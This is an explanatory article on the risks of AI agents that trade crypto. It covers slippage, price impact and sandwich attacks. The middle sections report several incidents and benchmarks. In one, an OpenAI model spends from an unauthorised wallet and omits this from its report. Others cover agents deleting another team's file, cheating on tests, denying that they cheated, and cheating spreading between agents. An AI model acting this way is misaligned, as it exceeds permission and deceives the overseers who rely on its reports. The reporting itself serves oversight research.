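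Some errors began with the owners' instructions. An owner might write a strategy of holding a token forever but also set the holding-period slider to short, and no model can follow both. Other owners asked their agents to "outperform" without saying what to buy or when to sell. In the live event, owners who specified exit conditions or parameter changes finished in profit 4.2 times as often as those who asked the agent to outperform or pick winners. The comparison was not randomised, and owners who wrote careful instructions may also have made better choices in other ways.

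### What "99.9% settlement success" counts

The event's 99.9% settlement rate covers only trades that had passed the software's checks, and a sale based on an invented rule such as "Rule A" passes those checks as easily as a sensible one. The rate could therefore have been the same whether agents invented rules for 57% of their sales or for 3%.

Suppose a model proposes 1,000 trades, the software rejects 100, and the network settles 899 of the remaining 900. The settlement rate is 99.9%, although only 89.9% of the proposals became trades. A 99.9% settlement rate means that about 300 of the event's roughly 300,000 on-chain actions failed to settle.

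Barton and colleagues also report a figure of 99.9%, but their test measured something different. They gave models an ordinary purchase or sale to make on an Ethereum exchange, along with the portfolio and market prices, and counted how often the model built a working transaction that did what the task required.

| Set-up | Correct swaps | Failures per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 87% | 130 |
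| Claude 4.6 (March 2026) | 96% | 40 |
| Claude 4.6 with the event's style of prompts and checks | 99.9% | 1 |

The difference between 96% and 99.9% is large for an agent that trades often. If errors are independent, an agent with a 96% success rate has less than a 2% chance of getting 100 swaps in a row right. At 99.9%, the chance is about 90%. The success rates come from the builders' internal evaluation of their own methods, which did not measure profit. The results do show that ordinary software can catch most mechanical mistakes, such as an impossible amount, but the same software would have allowed every DOGPANTS sale.

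The event used a version of Qwen3 from July 2025, which was well behind the best models of late 2026, and a newer model might invent fewer rules. Barton and colleagues expect careful prompts to remain necessary, because even a stronger model has to be told which instruction takes priority and how an unfamiliar token pays out. At least one flaw, the bias towards animal names, also appeared in Claude, GPT and Grok models.

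### An accidental gift of 52 million tokens

Unlike DX Terminal Pro's agents, Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own wallet and social media account, could send money to other people. In February 2026 it sent a stranger its entire holding of a memecoin, worth about $450,000 on paper, instead of the intended $300 or so. Its creator, pashpashpash, confirmed the transfer and traced the cause in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, identifies the creator as Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee.

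Strangers had issued the memecoin in the agent's name and given the agent about 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged online. Then its session crashed because the conversation history contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit. Pash started a new session, which wiped the agent's working memory, and told the agent to catch up by reading its old messages.

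From the messages it recovered the habit of giving tokens away. It did not recover the fact that it already owned 52 million of them, which it had never saved to a file. When someone asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana blockchain, about $320 in all), the agent bought roughly $300 worth of the memecoin, looked at its balance, saw 52 million tokens and assumed that it had just bought them all. The correct calculation was

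*tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before the purchase*

and the agent had only looked at the balance afterwards.

Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* says instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about a thousand times as many. Pash's version is more convincing because it explains why the agent sent its exact balance, which a misplaced decimal point would have matched only by coincidence. The transfer itself is not in doubt. The blockchain records both the transfer and the recipient's sale of some of the tokens for about $40,000, according to Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026).

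The $450,000 figure overstates the damage because it values the tokens at the market price, and there were too few buyers for anyone to sell 52 million tokens at that price. The agent had also received nearly all of them free. According to pashpashpash, publicity from the blunder increased trading in the token, and the agent earned fees from those trades. By the end of the day, the agent's wallet, which had started with $50,000, held more than $300,000, but a fund's depositors could not count on similar luck.

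A cap of $1,000 on each transfer would have stopped the payment, regardless of the balance the agent assumed it had. Keeping better track of the balance would also have helped. DX Terminal Pro's prompts always included the vault's current balances. Its team had found that retrieving older text from memory often made false statements more likely, because prices, settings and strategies had changed since. Lobstar Wilde, by contrast, had old conversations but no current balance after its reset.

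### Paying from someone else's wallet

Unlike Lobstar Wilde, which misunderstood what it owned, an OpenAI research model knew that it was using a wallet without permission. The tokens it spent had little real-world value because they existed only on Sepolia, a version of Ethereum where developers test programs before using real money. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes the incident based on OpenAI's published report.

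On 26 June 2026, OpenAI asked the model to update a cryptocurrency trading app and get its code running on Sepolia. Transactions there carry fees, which developers pay in test tokens that they can usually get free. *OpenAI Research Model Used Public Seed Phrase To Spend From Unauthorized Wallet* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the instructions allowed the model to deploy new contracts if it could not find suitable existing ones, but did not provide an account with tokens to pay the fees.

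It first tried services that give out free tokens, but failed. It then wrote a script to check 362 wallet addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases. A recovery phrase is a series of words that lets anyone who knows it spend what the wallet holds. The script found a wallet with enough tokens. According to its logs, the model considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and decided that this was acceptable, because the phrase was public and the tokens had no cash value. It completed the task, charged the fees to that wallet and left the spending out of its final report. OpenAI discovered this 91 days later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

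Neither of the model's excuses would apply to an ordinary wallet with real money in it, so the case is weak evidence that the model would have stolen anything valuable. We also can't tell from a single run how often such things happen. The case does show that a model can recognise that permission is in question and then decide in its own favour. OpenAI's report describes this as a model's ability to "substitute its own judgment about likely harm for the account holder's permission".

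A vault's limits would not have prevented this, because they only control what an agent does with the vault's money, and this model found a key to somebody else's money. DX Terminal Pro's agents could not have done the same, because they could only buy, sell and observe. An agent that can run its own code and browse the internet has no such restriction. A review of the fund's own wallet would not reveal the spending either, because the payment would come from another address. OpenAI has since blocked internet connections during similar tests and expanded its monitoring to cover all model activity.

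OpenAI's public list of cases in which its models broke instructions or safety rules had 19 entries by mid-October. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 complaints that users of various AI agents posted online. A language model labelled 237 of them as unauthorised access, 49 as misuse of credentials and 121 as severe. Nobody has verified the complaints, and people seldom post about agents that work properly, so these counts don't show how often agents misbehave.

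### How often agents break rules to finish a task

Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It uses controlled tests to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and did not report it.

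Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, several times each, and averaged the results:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

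Small differences in the table could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate, for example, is plausibly anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, so the choice of model matters a great deal. It may matter especially for crypto projects that use models with downloadable weights, as DX Terminal Pro did, because all four such models in this test cheated more often than the best closed models.

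An agent that cheats in only 0.8% of runs still has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs, if the runs are independent. But the scenarios give the agent an opportunity to cheat, and such opportunities are probably less common in most trading cycles. The figures are therefore better for choosing between models than for predicting how often a fund's agent will misbehave.

Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three versions of the prompt and checked each of the 1,518 attempts. Under the strictest version, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a warning than without one. The cheating also shifted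 from searching the web for answers toward probing the test's own computer systems.

Closing the loopholes seems to work better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study of agents that use software tools, found that simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points without making the agents worse at their tasks. This 87.7% relative reduction implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable, but the result is consistent with a trading limit working better in the contract than in the prompt.

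Models that almost never cheated on the benchmark's standard tasks did so more often on harder ones, where an honest solution was difficult to reach. The OpenAI model was in a similar position when it could not get free tokens. An owner who demands a fixed monthly return from an agent may create the same pressure in a falling market, although nobody has tested this with a live fund. In 72% of the benchmark's cheating episodes, the model wrote out its rationale, often presenting the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Someone monitoring the agent's reasoning could catch many of these cases, but would have to recognise bad arguments as well as admissions of cheating.

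Asking the agent afterwards what it did is less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A fund would therefore need to check an agent's account of its trades against the blockchain and the system's logs.

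Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat was a weak deterrent, as 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem, where 70% did so, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. If a fund's agents read a common log, it would therefore be safer to store rejected proposals separately, where only the auditors can see them.

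## How much does the agent's own trading move the price?

An agent that reads a price of $1 and places a large buy order will pay more than $1 per token, even if nobody else trades, because its own purchase raises the price. This effect is called price impact. In many liquidity pools, a formula determines its size, so the agent, or the software that checks its trades, can calculate it in advance.

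### One purchase, worked through

Uniswap popularised the constant-product rule. If a pool holds *x* dollars and *y* tokens, any trade must leave the product of the two reserves unchanged:

*x × y = k*

Take a pool with $1,000,000 (in a dollar-backed token) and 1,000,000 TOK, an invented token. The price is the ratio of the reserves, *x ÷ y*, so it starts at $1. An agent pays in $100,000 and, for now, there is no fee. The pool then has $1,100,000, and to keep the product at a trillion it must hold 909,091 TOK. It pays out the other 90,909. For any payment of *d* dollars,

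*tokens received = y − k ÷ (x + d) = y × d ÷ (x + d)*

The agent has paid an average of $1.10 per token, 10% above the starting price of $1.00. The pool's price has risen 21%, to 1,100,000 ÷ 909,091, or $1.21, and the next buyer starts from there. In *Optimal execution on Uniswap v2/v3 under transient price impact*, Baude, Challet and Muni Toke (2026) also derive that, for small trades, the pool's price moves about twice as far as the average price the trader gets.

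A pool with a fee *φ* subtracts it from the payment before applying the rule:

*tokens received = y × (1 − φ)d ÷ (x + (1 − φ)d)*

The agent gets 90,661 TOK with Uniswap v2's 0.3% fee and 89,004 TOK with the 2.3% fee that DX Terminal Pro charged. In both cases, price impact costs more than the fee, since it reduces what the agent receives by 9,091 TOK before any fee. For a $1,000 order, price impact costs about $1 and the 0.3% fee costs $3.

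If the agent's command fixes the number of tokens instead of the payment, the cost climbs faster. *Strategic Analysis of Just-In-Time Liquidity Provision in Concentrated Liquidity Market Makers* (2025) gives the example of a buyer who takes 10 of a pool's 100 ETH and pays 11.1% above the starting price. A buyer who takes half of the reserve pays an average of twice the starting price, and no payment is large enough to take all of it.

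DX Terminal Pro capped each trade as a share of the vault, which does little to control price impact. Five percent of a $10 million fund is $500,000, enough to push TOK from $1 to $2.25. The vaults in DX Terminal Pro were much smaller. Barton and colleagues report about $20 million of volume over roughly 300,000 on-chain actions, or about $67 per action. A typical trade therefore probably moved prices very little by itself.

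### Profits that disappear in a sale

After the $100,000 purchase, the agent holds 90,909 TOK at a market price of $1.21. Its accounts show them as worth $110,000, a 10% profit within seconds. If it sells immediately, before anyone else trades, it gets back its $100,000 minus fees. If other traders first bring the price back to $1, the same tokens sell for $83,333.

The gap grows with the size of the holding. A sale of *s* tokens brings in

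*dollars received = x × s ÷ (y + s)*

so a holding of 500,000 TOK, which a fund would value at $500,000, sells for $333,333 in the original pool:

| TOK held | Value at the market price of $1 | Received if sold at once, before fees |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $9,901 |
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $90,909 |
| 500,000 | $500,000 | $333,333 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| 9,000,000 | $9,000,000 | $900,000 |

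A fund can use this gap to raise its own net asset value. Suppose it has 500,000 TOK and $100,000 in cash, worth $600,000 in total at market prices. If it spends the cash on more TOK, it will hold 590,909 TOK at $1.21 each, and its net asset value will rise 19% to $715,000. But if it then sold all its TOK, it would have $433,333 in cash, the same as if it had sold before the purchase. With fees, it would have less.

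A manager could deliberately buy a token to push up its price and report a good month. An agent could do the same by accident if it mistakes the price rise from its own purchase for demand and buys again. A rule that blocks trades which reduce net asset value, like the one in RigoBlock's trading software, would not catch this if it took its prices from the pool where the agent trades, because each purchase would look like a gain. In a shared vault, anyone who withdraws at the inflated value takes money from those who stay.

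Valuing each holding at what an immediate sale would bring avoids the problem. This can undervalue a fund that has time to sell gradually, so it makes sense to report both figures.

### What the agents' treasuries held

AI agents have mostly bought small tokens, for which the effect of their own trading on the price matters. Yu and colleagues examined the treasuries of ten agent projects and found that all ten had at least one token with a market value under $10 million among their largest holdings. Most of the portfolios consisted mainly of such tokens and the main currency of the blockchain or platform. By contrast, every top holding in the treasuries of Uniswap, Aave and Arbitrum, three large crypto projects, had a market value above $50 million.

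Market value is the last price times the number of tokens, so it can be much larger than the money available to buy them. If 10 million TOK existed, their market value would be $10 million, but the holders of the 9 million TOK outside the pool could get only $900,000 in total by selling them to the pool. Yu and colleagues attribute the agents' poor performance partly to shallow liquidity, which meant that the agents' own trades moved the price, but they did not measure the effect of individual trades.

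The same problem affects the profits they report. Eleven treasuries on the Solana blockchain, most of them from the same group, had combined gains of $34.3 million at the latest count in early 2026. This total includes unsold tokens at their market price, with no deduction for how much selling them would lower that price. Yu and colleagues call these "paper gains" and suggest that agents should report returns adjusted for liquidity.

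Some treasuries also hold the project's own token. *The CoinAlg Bind* (Fábrega, Austgen and colleagues, 2026) lists the main holdings of seven AI-run investment projects, four of which (ai16z, Aiccelerate, AIXBT and Axelrod) held their own token. Enthusiasm for such a project raises the reported value of its treasury, even if its trading has earned nothing, but selling the tokens to realise that value would push down their price.

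Simulated trading doesn't show how much an agent's own orders would move the price. According to Barton and colleagues, the successor to DX Terminal Pro filled simulated orders at the live market price, whatever their size. Price impact may be small for orders of a few thousand dollars in busy markets, but an agent with a good record at that size could lose money trading a hundred times as much.

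### The largest trade within a limit

The formula can be turned round to find the largest order that stays within a chosen limit. The average price of a fee-free purchase is (*x* + *d*) ÷ *y*, and the starting price is *x* ÷ *y*. Dividing one by the other gives 1 + *d* ÷ *x*, so the average price exceeds the starting price by exactly *d* ÷ *x*, the payment as a share of the pool's dollars. *Complex Markets and Mean Field Games* (2026) uses the same formula and points out that the effect is stronger in small pools. To keep the increase to a limit *m*,

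*largest payment = m × x*

If the limit applies to the pool's price after the trade, the calculation uses the square of that ratio, and

*largest payment = x × (√(1 + m) − 1)*

| Limit | Largest purchase if the limit applies to the average price | Largest purchase if it applies to the final price |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $4,988 |
| 5% | $50,000 | $24,695 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $48,809 |
| 25% | $250,000 | $118,034 |

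An owner who sets "1% price impact" therefore needs to know which price the software uses and whether the limit includes fees. A fee adds *φ* ÷ (1 − *φ*) to the increase in the average price, so with a 0.3% fee and a 1% limit on the total, the largest purchase drops to $6,991. With a 2.3% fee, the same limit blocks every purchase.

Repeated trades get around both this limit and a cap on trade size. Ten purchases of $10,000 each satisfy the 1% rule for the average price, but together they raise the pool's price by 21% if nobody sells in between. The software can prevent this by comparing each trade's price with an earlier price, such as the average over the past hour, but it will then also block reasonable trades after the market has moved for other reasons.

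### A tolerance of 1.21% and a loss of $50 million

Software usually calculates a trade's minimum output from a quote and the slippage tolerance:

*minimum output = quoted output × (1 − slippage tolerance)*

With a quote of 90,909 TOK and a tolerance of 1%, the minimum is 90,000. If another buyer trades first and the pool can deliver only 89,000, the contract cancels the trade. A tight tolerance makes more trades fail in a fast market, while a loose one exposes the trade to a sandwich attack.

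But the quote already includes the trade's own price impact. In the same pool, a $1,000,000 order would be quoted 500,000 TOK, an average of $2 each. A 1% tolerance allows the trade as long as it delivers at least 495,000 TOK, even though the buyer is paying twice the market price. To limit price impact as well, the software has to calculate the minimum from the market price before the trade, preferably taken from an independent source.

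On 12 March 2026, a human trader used Aave's website to exchange $50.4 million of a dollar-backed token for AAVE, Aave's own token, and received about $36,000 worth. The Block's *Aave and CoW Swap publish dueling post-mortems* (2026) summarises reports in which Aave and CoW Swap, the service that carried out the trade, both confirmed this. The website had displayed a warning of 99.9% price impact, and the trader had ticked a box on a phone to accept that the whole amount could be lost.

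The slippage tolerance did not protect the trader because the quoted terms were already bad. The tolerance was 1.21%, and the trade delivered 0.7% more than its terms required, according to DeFi Rate's *A $50M Lesson* (2026). DeFi Rate reports an original quote below 140 AAVE, while The Block reports about 329. The Block's figure fits the result better, since the trader received around 325.

The constant-product formula explains the outcome. The Block reports that the last step of the trade went through a pool on the exchange SushiSwap that held about $73,000. Half of that, some $36,500, would have been AAVE, and under the formula a $50 million payment buys 99.9% of it. Aave blamed "the routing of a large trade through a market with poor liquidity", yyctrader reports in *CoW Swap Points to Legacy Code and Solver Failures in $50M Loss*.

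CoW Swap found that its own software had made the loss worse. Competing programs called solvers propose routes for each order, and the best proposals would have returned AAVE worth $5–6 million, but CoW Swap's checks rejected them for exceeding an outdated limit on computation. One solver later found a better route and twice won the right to execute the order, but never submitted a transaction. Even the rejected routes would have lost about 90% of the money, so no routing software could have prevented most of the loss on an order of this size in a single trade.

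An earlier version of the website had a fixed cap on slippage, but its December 2025 replacement did not, according to Rekt's *Price Impact Kills*. After the loss, Aave announced a block on swaps with more than 25% price impact, which users can switch off in the settings. The block would have stopped this trade, but 25% is a loose limit for a fund. If the 25% refers to the shortfall in tokens received, a fund could still spend $333,333 in the TOK pool and get tokens worth $250,000 at the starting price.

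An AI agent using a website can tick a box as easily as a person can, so a limit on price impact, like the other limits, should be set in the vault contract or the checking software.

### Splitting an order over time

Splitting a large order into smaller ones helps only if the price recovers between them. Without fees, ten $10,000 purchases in quick succession yield the same 90,909 TOK as a single $100,000 purchase, because each starts at the price where the last one ended. If the price returns to $1 after every purchase, the ten yield 99,010 TOK in total.

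How far the price recovers depends on other traders. When a token also trades elsewhere at $1, arbitrageurs (traders who profit from price differences between markets) sell it into the more expensive pool until the prices roughly match. A new memecoin with only one pool has no outside price to return to, so its price may recover slowly or not at all.

Baude and colleagues worked out the best schedule for selling a large holding in a constant-product pool. If the price recovers steadily after each sale, the seller should make larger sales at the start and end and smaller ones in between. The first sale gets an undisturbed price, and the last one can't lower the price for any later sale. If the price never recovers, the seller should sell everything at once. Their mathematical model assumes trades are small compared with the pool, so these results are a poor guide to selling a holding half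 the pool's size.

Splitting doesn't increase a percentage fee, since 2.3% of $100,000 is the same in one piece or ten. It does multiply the flat cost of sending a transaction. If that cost is *g* and the price recovers fully after each of *n* equal purchases, then approximately

*total cost = d² ÷ (n × x) + n × g*

and the cheapest number of purchases is *d* ÷ √(*g* × *x*). For a $100,000 order and a cost of $2 per transaction, that is 71 purchases, with a total cost of about $280 instead of more than $9,000.

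But at one purchase every five minutes, 71 purchases take almost six hours. If the price rises steadily by 5% over that time, the agent gets about $2,400 less of the token for its money, far more than the $280. A fall would save it a similar amount. Spreading out the purchases therefore replaces a known cost with an uncertain one, and it is a poor choice for an agent that buys because it expects the price to rise soon. A regular pattern of purchases also makes the next one easy for other traders to predict.

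Some pools can carry out an order gradually and automatically, so the trader pays the transaction cost only once. *Optimal Routing in the Presence of Hooks* (Chitra, Kulkarni and Srinivasan, 2025) compares this with a strategy that waits for favourable moments and pays for every transaction. In a simulated sale of 1,000 units of an asset priced at $5,000 each, the waiting strategy earned more when the price was volatile enough. However, the model assumes that the seller has a good estimate of the volatility and nobody interferes with the sequence of transactions.

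### Using several pools at once

An agent that cannot wait can divide its order between pools. With two pools identical to the TOK pool, spending $50,000 in each buys 95,238 TOK in total, compared with 90,909 for spending $100,000 in one. When the pools have the same price and fee but different sizes, the best split is proportional to their reserves. Software called a router calculates the split and can also trade through a third token if that is cheaper. Chitra and colleagues report that nearly half of all Uniswap trades pass through more than one pool.

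Routing a trade across several pools works immediately, so the price has no time to drift. But each additional pool adds to the transaction cost, and a route through a third token usually adds a second fee. The small tokens that agents tend to buy are the least likely to have other pools, and a vault's allowlist may exclude any that exist. Each pool also adds a contract that the fund depends on.

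### Liquidity concentrated in a price range

Since its third version, Uniswap has let people who supply a pool's reserves choose the range of prices at which others can trade against their money. Suppose the owners of the $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 TOK offer them only between $0.80 and $1.25. Within that range, the pool behaves like a constant-product pool with about 9.5 times the reserves:

| Trade | Reserves available at every price | Same reserves, only between $0.80 and $1.25 |
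|---|---|---|
| Spend $100,000 | 90,909 TOK, final price $1.21 | 98,955 TOK, final price $1.02 |
| Sell 500,000 TOK | $333,333, final price $0.44 | $474,931, final price $0.90 |

The advantage ends at the edge of the range. A purchase of about $1.12 million takes all the TOK in the pool, leaving none to buy at any price. Once the price falls to $0.80, the pool has no dollars left, and the fund gets nothing for any more TOK it tries to sell there. In the ordinary pool, the fund could still sell at a lower price.

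To work out its price impact, an agent needs to know how much money is available at each price its trade will pass through, not just the total reserves. The owners of that money can withdraw or move it at any time. Baude and colleagues modelled a pool in which liquidity was lower below a certain price. The best selling schedule depended on how close the current price was to that threshold, because each token sold below it moves the price further.

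## Who profits from knowing the agent's trades in advance?

A fund's large trades move the price against it, and someone who knows about a trade beforehand can make the price even worse and keep the difference. Outsiders can find out by watching the network's queue of pending transactions or by working out what the agent will do next, and the people who run the agent may already know.

### A sandwich attack on one purchase

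In a sandwich attack, the attacker buys just before someone else's purchase and sells just after it. Suppose the agent is about to spend $100,000 in the earlier pool, which holds $1,000,000 and 1,000,000 TOK. Ignoring fees, this would normally buy 90,909 TOK.

1. The attacker spends $50,000 and receives 47,619 TOK. The pool's price rises from $1.00 to $1.10.
2. The agent spends its $100,000 and receives 82,816 TOK, 8.9% fewer than it would have without the attack. The price rises to $1.32.
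3. The attacker sells the 47,619 TOK for $59,707, a gain of $9,707.

The attacker ends up with no TOK, so the pool has given up only the tokens that the agent received. If the agent pays *d* dollars and receives *T* tokens, then

*attacker's gain = d − x × T ÷ (y − T)*

The subtracted term is what the same tokens would have cost in an undisturbed pool. Here that is $90,293, and the attacker keeps the remaining $9,707 of the agent's $100,000.

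With a slippage tolerance of 5%, the agent would refuse anything below 86,364 TOK, and this attack would only cancel the trade. But the minimum is written into the transaction, so an attacker who can read it can choose a first purchase that just satisfies it. Spending about $27,200 first still gains about $5,500:

| Agent's slippage tolerance | Attacker's first purchase | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
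| 1% | $5,278 | $1,099 |
| 5% | $27,216 | $5,473 |
| 10% | $56,672 | $10,891 |
| 50% (the loosest setting in DX Terminal Pro) | $434,082 | $52,381 |

Fees protect small trades because the attacker pays them twice. An attack is profitable only if the agent's payment, as a share of the pool's dollars, exceeds the fee rate. In the TOK pool, a 0.3% fee makes purchases below about $3,000 unprofitable to attack, and a 2.3% fee raises that threshold to roughly $24,000. The average trade in DX Terminal Pro was about $67, so a single trade was probably not worth attacking.

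### Hiding a trade until it settles

On Ethereum, a transaction normally waits in a public queue, the mempool, until a specialist called a block builder puts it in a block. An attacker can read the trade there and pay the builder to place one transaction before it and another after it. Algithami therefore advises agents to treat the mempool as adversarial.

A private relay sends the transaction directly to block builders, so it never appears in the public queue. The sender must trust the relay and the builders. Some relays also run an order-flow auction, in which they show details of the trade to professional traders, who bid for the right to trade immediately after it. These relays pass part of the winning bid to the sender. The auction rejects bids that would trade ahead of the sender, but the bidders have still seen details of the trade.

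Base, where DX Terminal Pro ran, has no public queue. A single operator receives all transactions and decides their order.

A batch auction collects orders for a short time and fills those for the same two tokens at one price. Their sequence therefore doesn't matter, and an attacker who buys and sells within the batch gains nothing. CoW Swap, which handled the $50 million Aave trade, is the best-known example. An attacker who knows that an order is coming can still buy before the batch and sell after it.

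### What sandwich attacks cost

In *No Place to Hide*, Heimbach, Solmaz and colleagues (2026) searched trades from July 2023 to June 2026 for sandwich attacks on transactions that some mechanism was supposed to protect. They counted only bots with at least 100 such attacks, to avoid mistaking ordinary fast trading for sandwiching.

| Blockchain | Attacks on protected trades | Bots | Attackers' profit after fees |
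|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | 28.0 million | 8,631 | $345.2 million |
| Tron | 38,567 | 12 | $642,542 |
| Ethereum | 30,607 | 7 | $254,566 |
| Base | 1,889 | 4 | $2,416 |
| Arbitrum and Monad | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Solana, where several AI-agent treasuries hold their money, is by far the most dangerous of the six. It still had about 20,000 attacks a day after October 2025. By then the victims were concentrated among the users of a few trading apps. Users of one app, Axiom, made up more than 37% of victims from the second quarter of 2025 onwards. Once an anti-front-running flag became available, Axiom switched it on for 98.5% of these users' attacked transactions, but the flag restricts only one of the routes by which transactions reach the network.

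On Ethereum, order-flow auctions are the most likely source of the leaks. About two-thirds of the victims of successful attacks appeared in the records of at least one auction. In some cases, the attacker may have combined data from two auctions, one that hides parts of each trade but publishes a scrambled identifier, and another that publishes trades mixed with decoys. An attacker could scramble the second auction's identifiers in the same way and look for matches to find the real trades. Heimbach and colleagues consider this plausible but can't prove that the attackers did it. They want relays and auctions to make sure that their disclosures stay safe when a trader sends the same transaction through several of them. They also suggest that auctions withhold trades in tokens with no second pool, since honest bidders have little to gain from them. This matters for agents that buy small tokens,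 as 68% of the Ethereum victims traded a pair with only one active pool.

Private routing still helps. Heimbach and colleagues found 1.79 million sandwiches in Ethereum's public mempool over the same three years, about 58 times the number on private trades. The share of swaps sent publicly fell from 60% to below 20% in that time. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025), in *Sandwiched and Silent*, found that about 40% of victims switched to private routing within 60 days of an attack. They also counted 2,932 attacks on private trades in November and December 2024, with total losses of $409,237 and a median loss of $27. Heimbach and colleagues found substantially fewer for those months, partly because gaps in a data source had made some public trades look private in Mancino and Rezzoli's count.

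Published loss figures can be badly wrong for the small tokens that agents favour. In March 2026, a popular dashboard showed $4.75 million in sandwich profits on Ethereum over 30 days. *When Frontrunning is Alchemy*, a post on the forum of Flashbots, which runs a private relay, traced 99% of this to three trades in nearly worthless tokens. In one, the dashboard showed a $1.79 million loss for a trader who had spent $1.44. Without the three errors, the average loss per attacked trade falls from $98 to $22, and the month's total falls to about $1.3 million.

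*How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (Gogol, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) studied networks such as Base that settle on Ethereum and keep pending trades private. It found that most apparent sandwich attacks there were false positives and that the median one lost money. But one case on Base shows that keeping pending trades private doesn't protect a trader whose next move is obvious, such as an agent running on a timer. In early 2025, three wallets sold a similar amount of ETH for a different token roughly every two minutes, more than 230 times. A bot bought each token a block or two beforehand and sold it a block or two afterwards, apparently without seeing any pending trade. It succeeded only about half the time and made $206 before fees.

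### The choice between a secret and a public strategy

A fund can keep its strategy secret to prevent outsiders from trading ahead of it, but its investors then have to trust insiders not to use the strategy to profit at their expense. Fábrega and colleagues call this dilemma the CoinAlg Bind. A CoinAlg, or collective investment algorithm, is any trading algorithm that a group of investors shares, whether it pools their money or trades separate accounts. All seven AI-run projects in their survey kept their strategies secret, as did the five large robo-advisers (automated investment services) they listed.

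Their definition of privacy depends on how well outsiders can predict the next trade, whether or not the code is published. In each state of the market, the strategy has a true probability for every possible trade, and outsiders have their own estimates based on public information. The gap between the two is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences in probability and runs from 0 to 1. A strategy is ε-private if

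*average gap between the public estimate and the truth ≥ ε*

for any finite set of market states. If a fund is certain to buy TOK and outsiders think buying and selling equally likely, the gap is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. If outsiders can run a copy of the strategy, the gap is zero.

Economic fairness is defined by an imaginary contest. An insider who can predict the fund's trades places orders before and after each one for a fixed number of rounds. In a separate copy of the market, an outsider does the same using only public information. The fund is (α, t)-fair if, for every insider, there is some outsider for whom

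*probability that their gains differ by more than α ≤ t*

For example, with α = $10,000 and t = 5%, an insider would have at most a 5% chance of beating a capable outsider by more than $10,000.

This definition of fairness is narrow because it compares insiders with outsiders and leaves out how the investors do. A fund that publishes every trade in advance would be perfectly fair by this definition, since everyone could sandwich its trades equally well, but its investors would still lose money.

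### What secrecy allows

By Theorem 1, a fund that is unfair for some α and t above zero is also ε-private for some ε above zero, so insiders can have an advantage only if something is secret. The proof uses gains to test whether the fund's true trades contain information that isn't public. They must, because the insider's method earns more from the true trades than any method can earn from public information alone.

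The proof shows only that outsiders must be missing something in at least one state, which is slightly less than the theorem states. "Any finite set of market states" includes a set with only one state, so the definition literally requires a gap in every state. A strategy that is secret on most days and obvious on one would then not count as private, although insiders could still exploit it on the other days.

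Secrecy doesn't guarantee that insiders gain, as Fábrega and colleagues acknowledge. Knowing about a $67 trade in a large pool is worthless if the fees exceed the possible profit. Theorem 2 therefore covers only secrets that are worth money. Let *V* be the most that someone could extract with full knowledge of the trades, and *u* the fraction of it that public information makes available. Then

*insider's advantage = at least (1 − u) × V*

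If full knowledge of the TOK purchase is worth $9,707 and public information lets outsiders capture 40% of that, an insider has an advantage of about $5,800. This result follows almost directly from the definitions and holds only if *u* is below 100%. Fábrega and colleagues support it with theory and simulation, but they document no case of an insider trading against an AI-run fund.

The potential insiders at a fund run by an AI agent include the developers, whoever runs the server, and possibly the company that provides the model, if it can read the prompts. They need not change the agent's behaviour to profit, so a slightly worse price would be the only unusual thing the vault contract's limits could detect.

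### What publication costs

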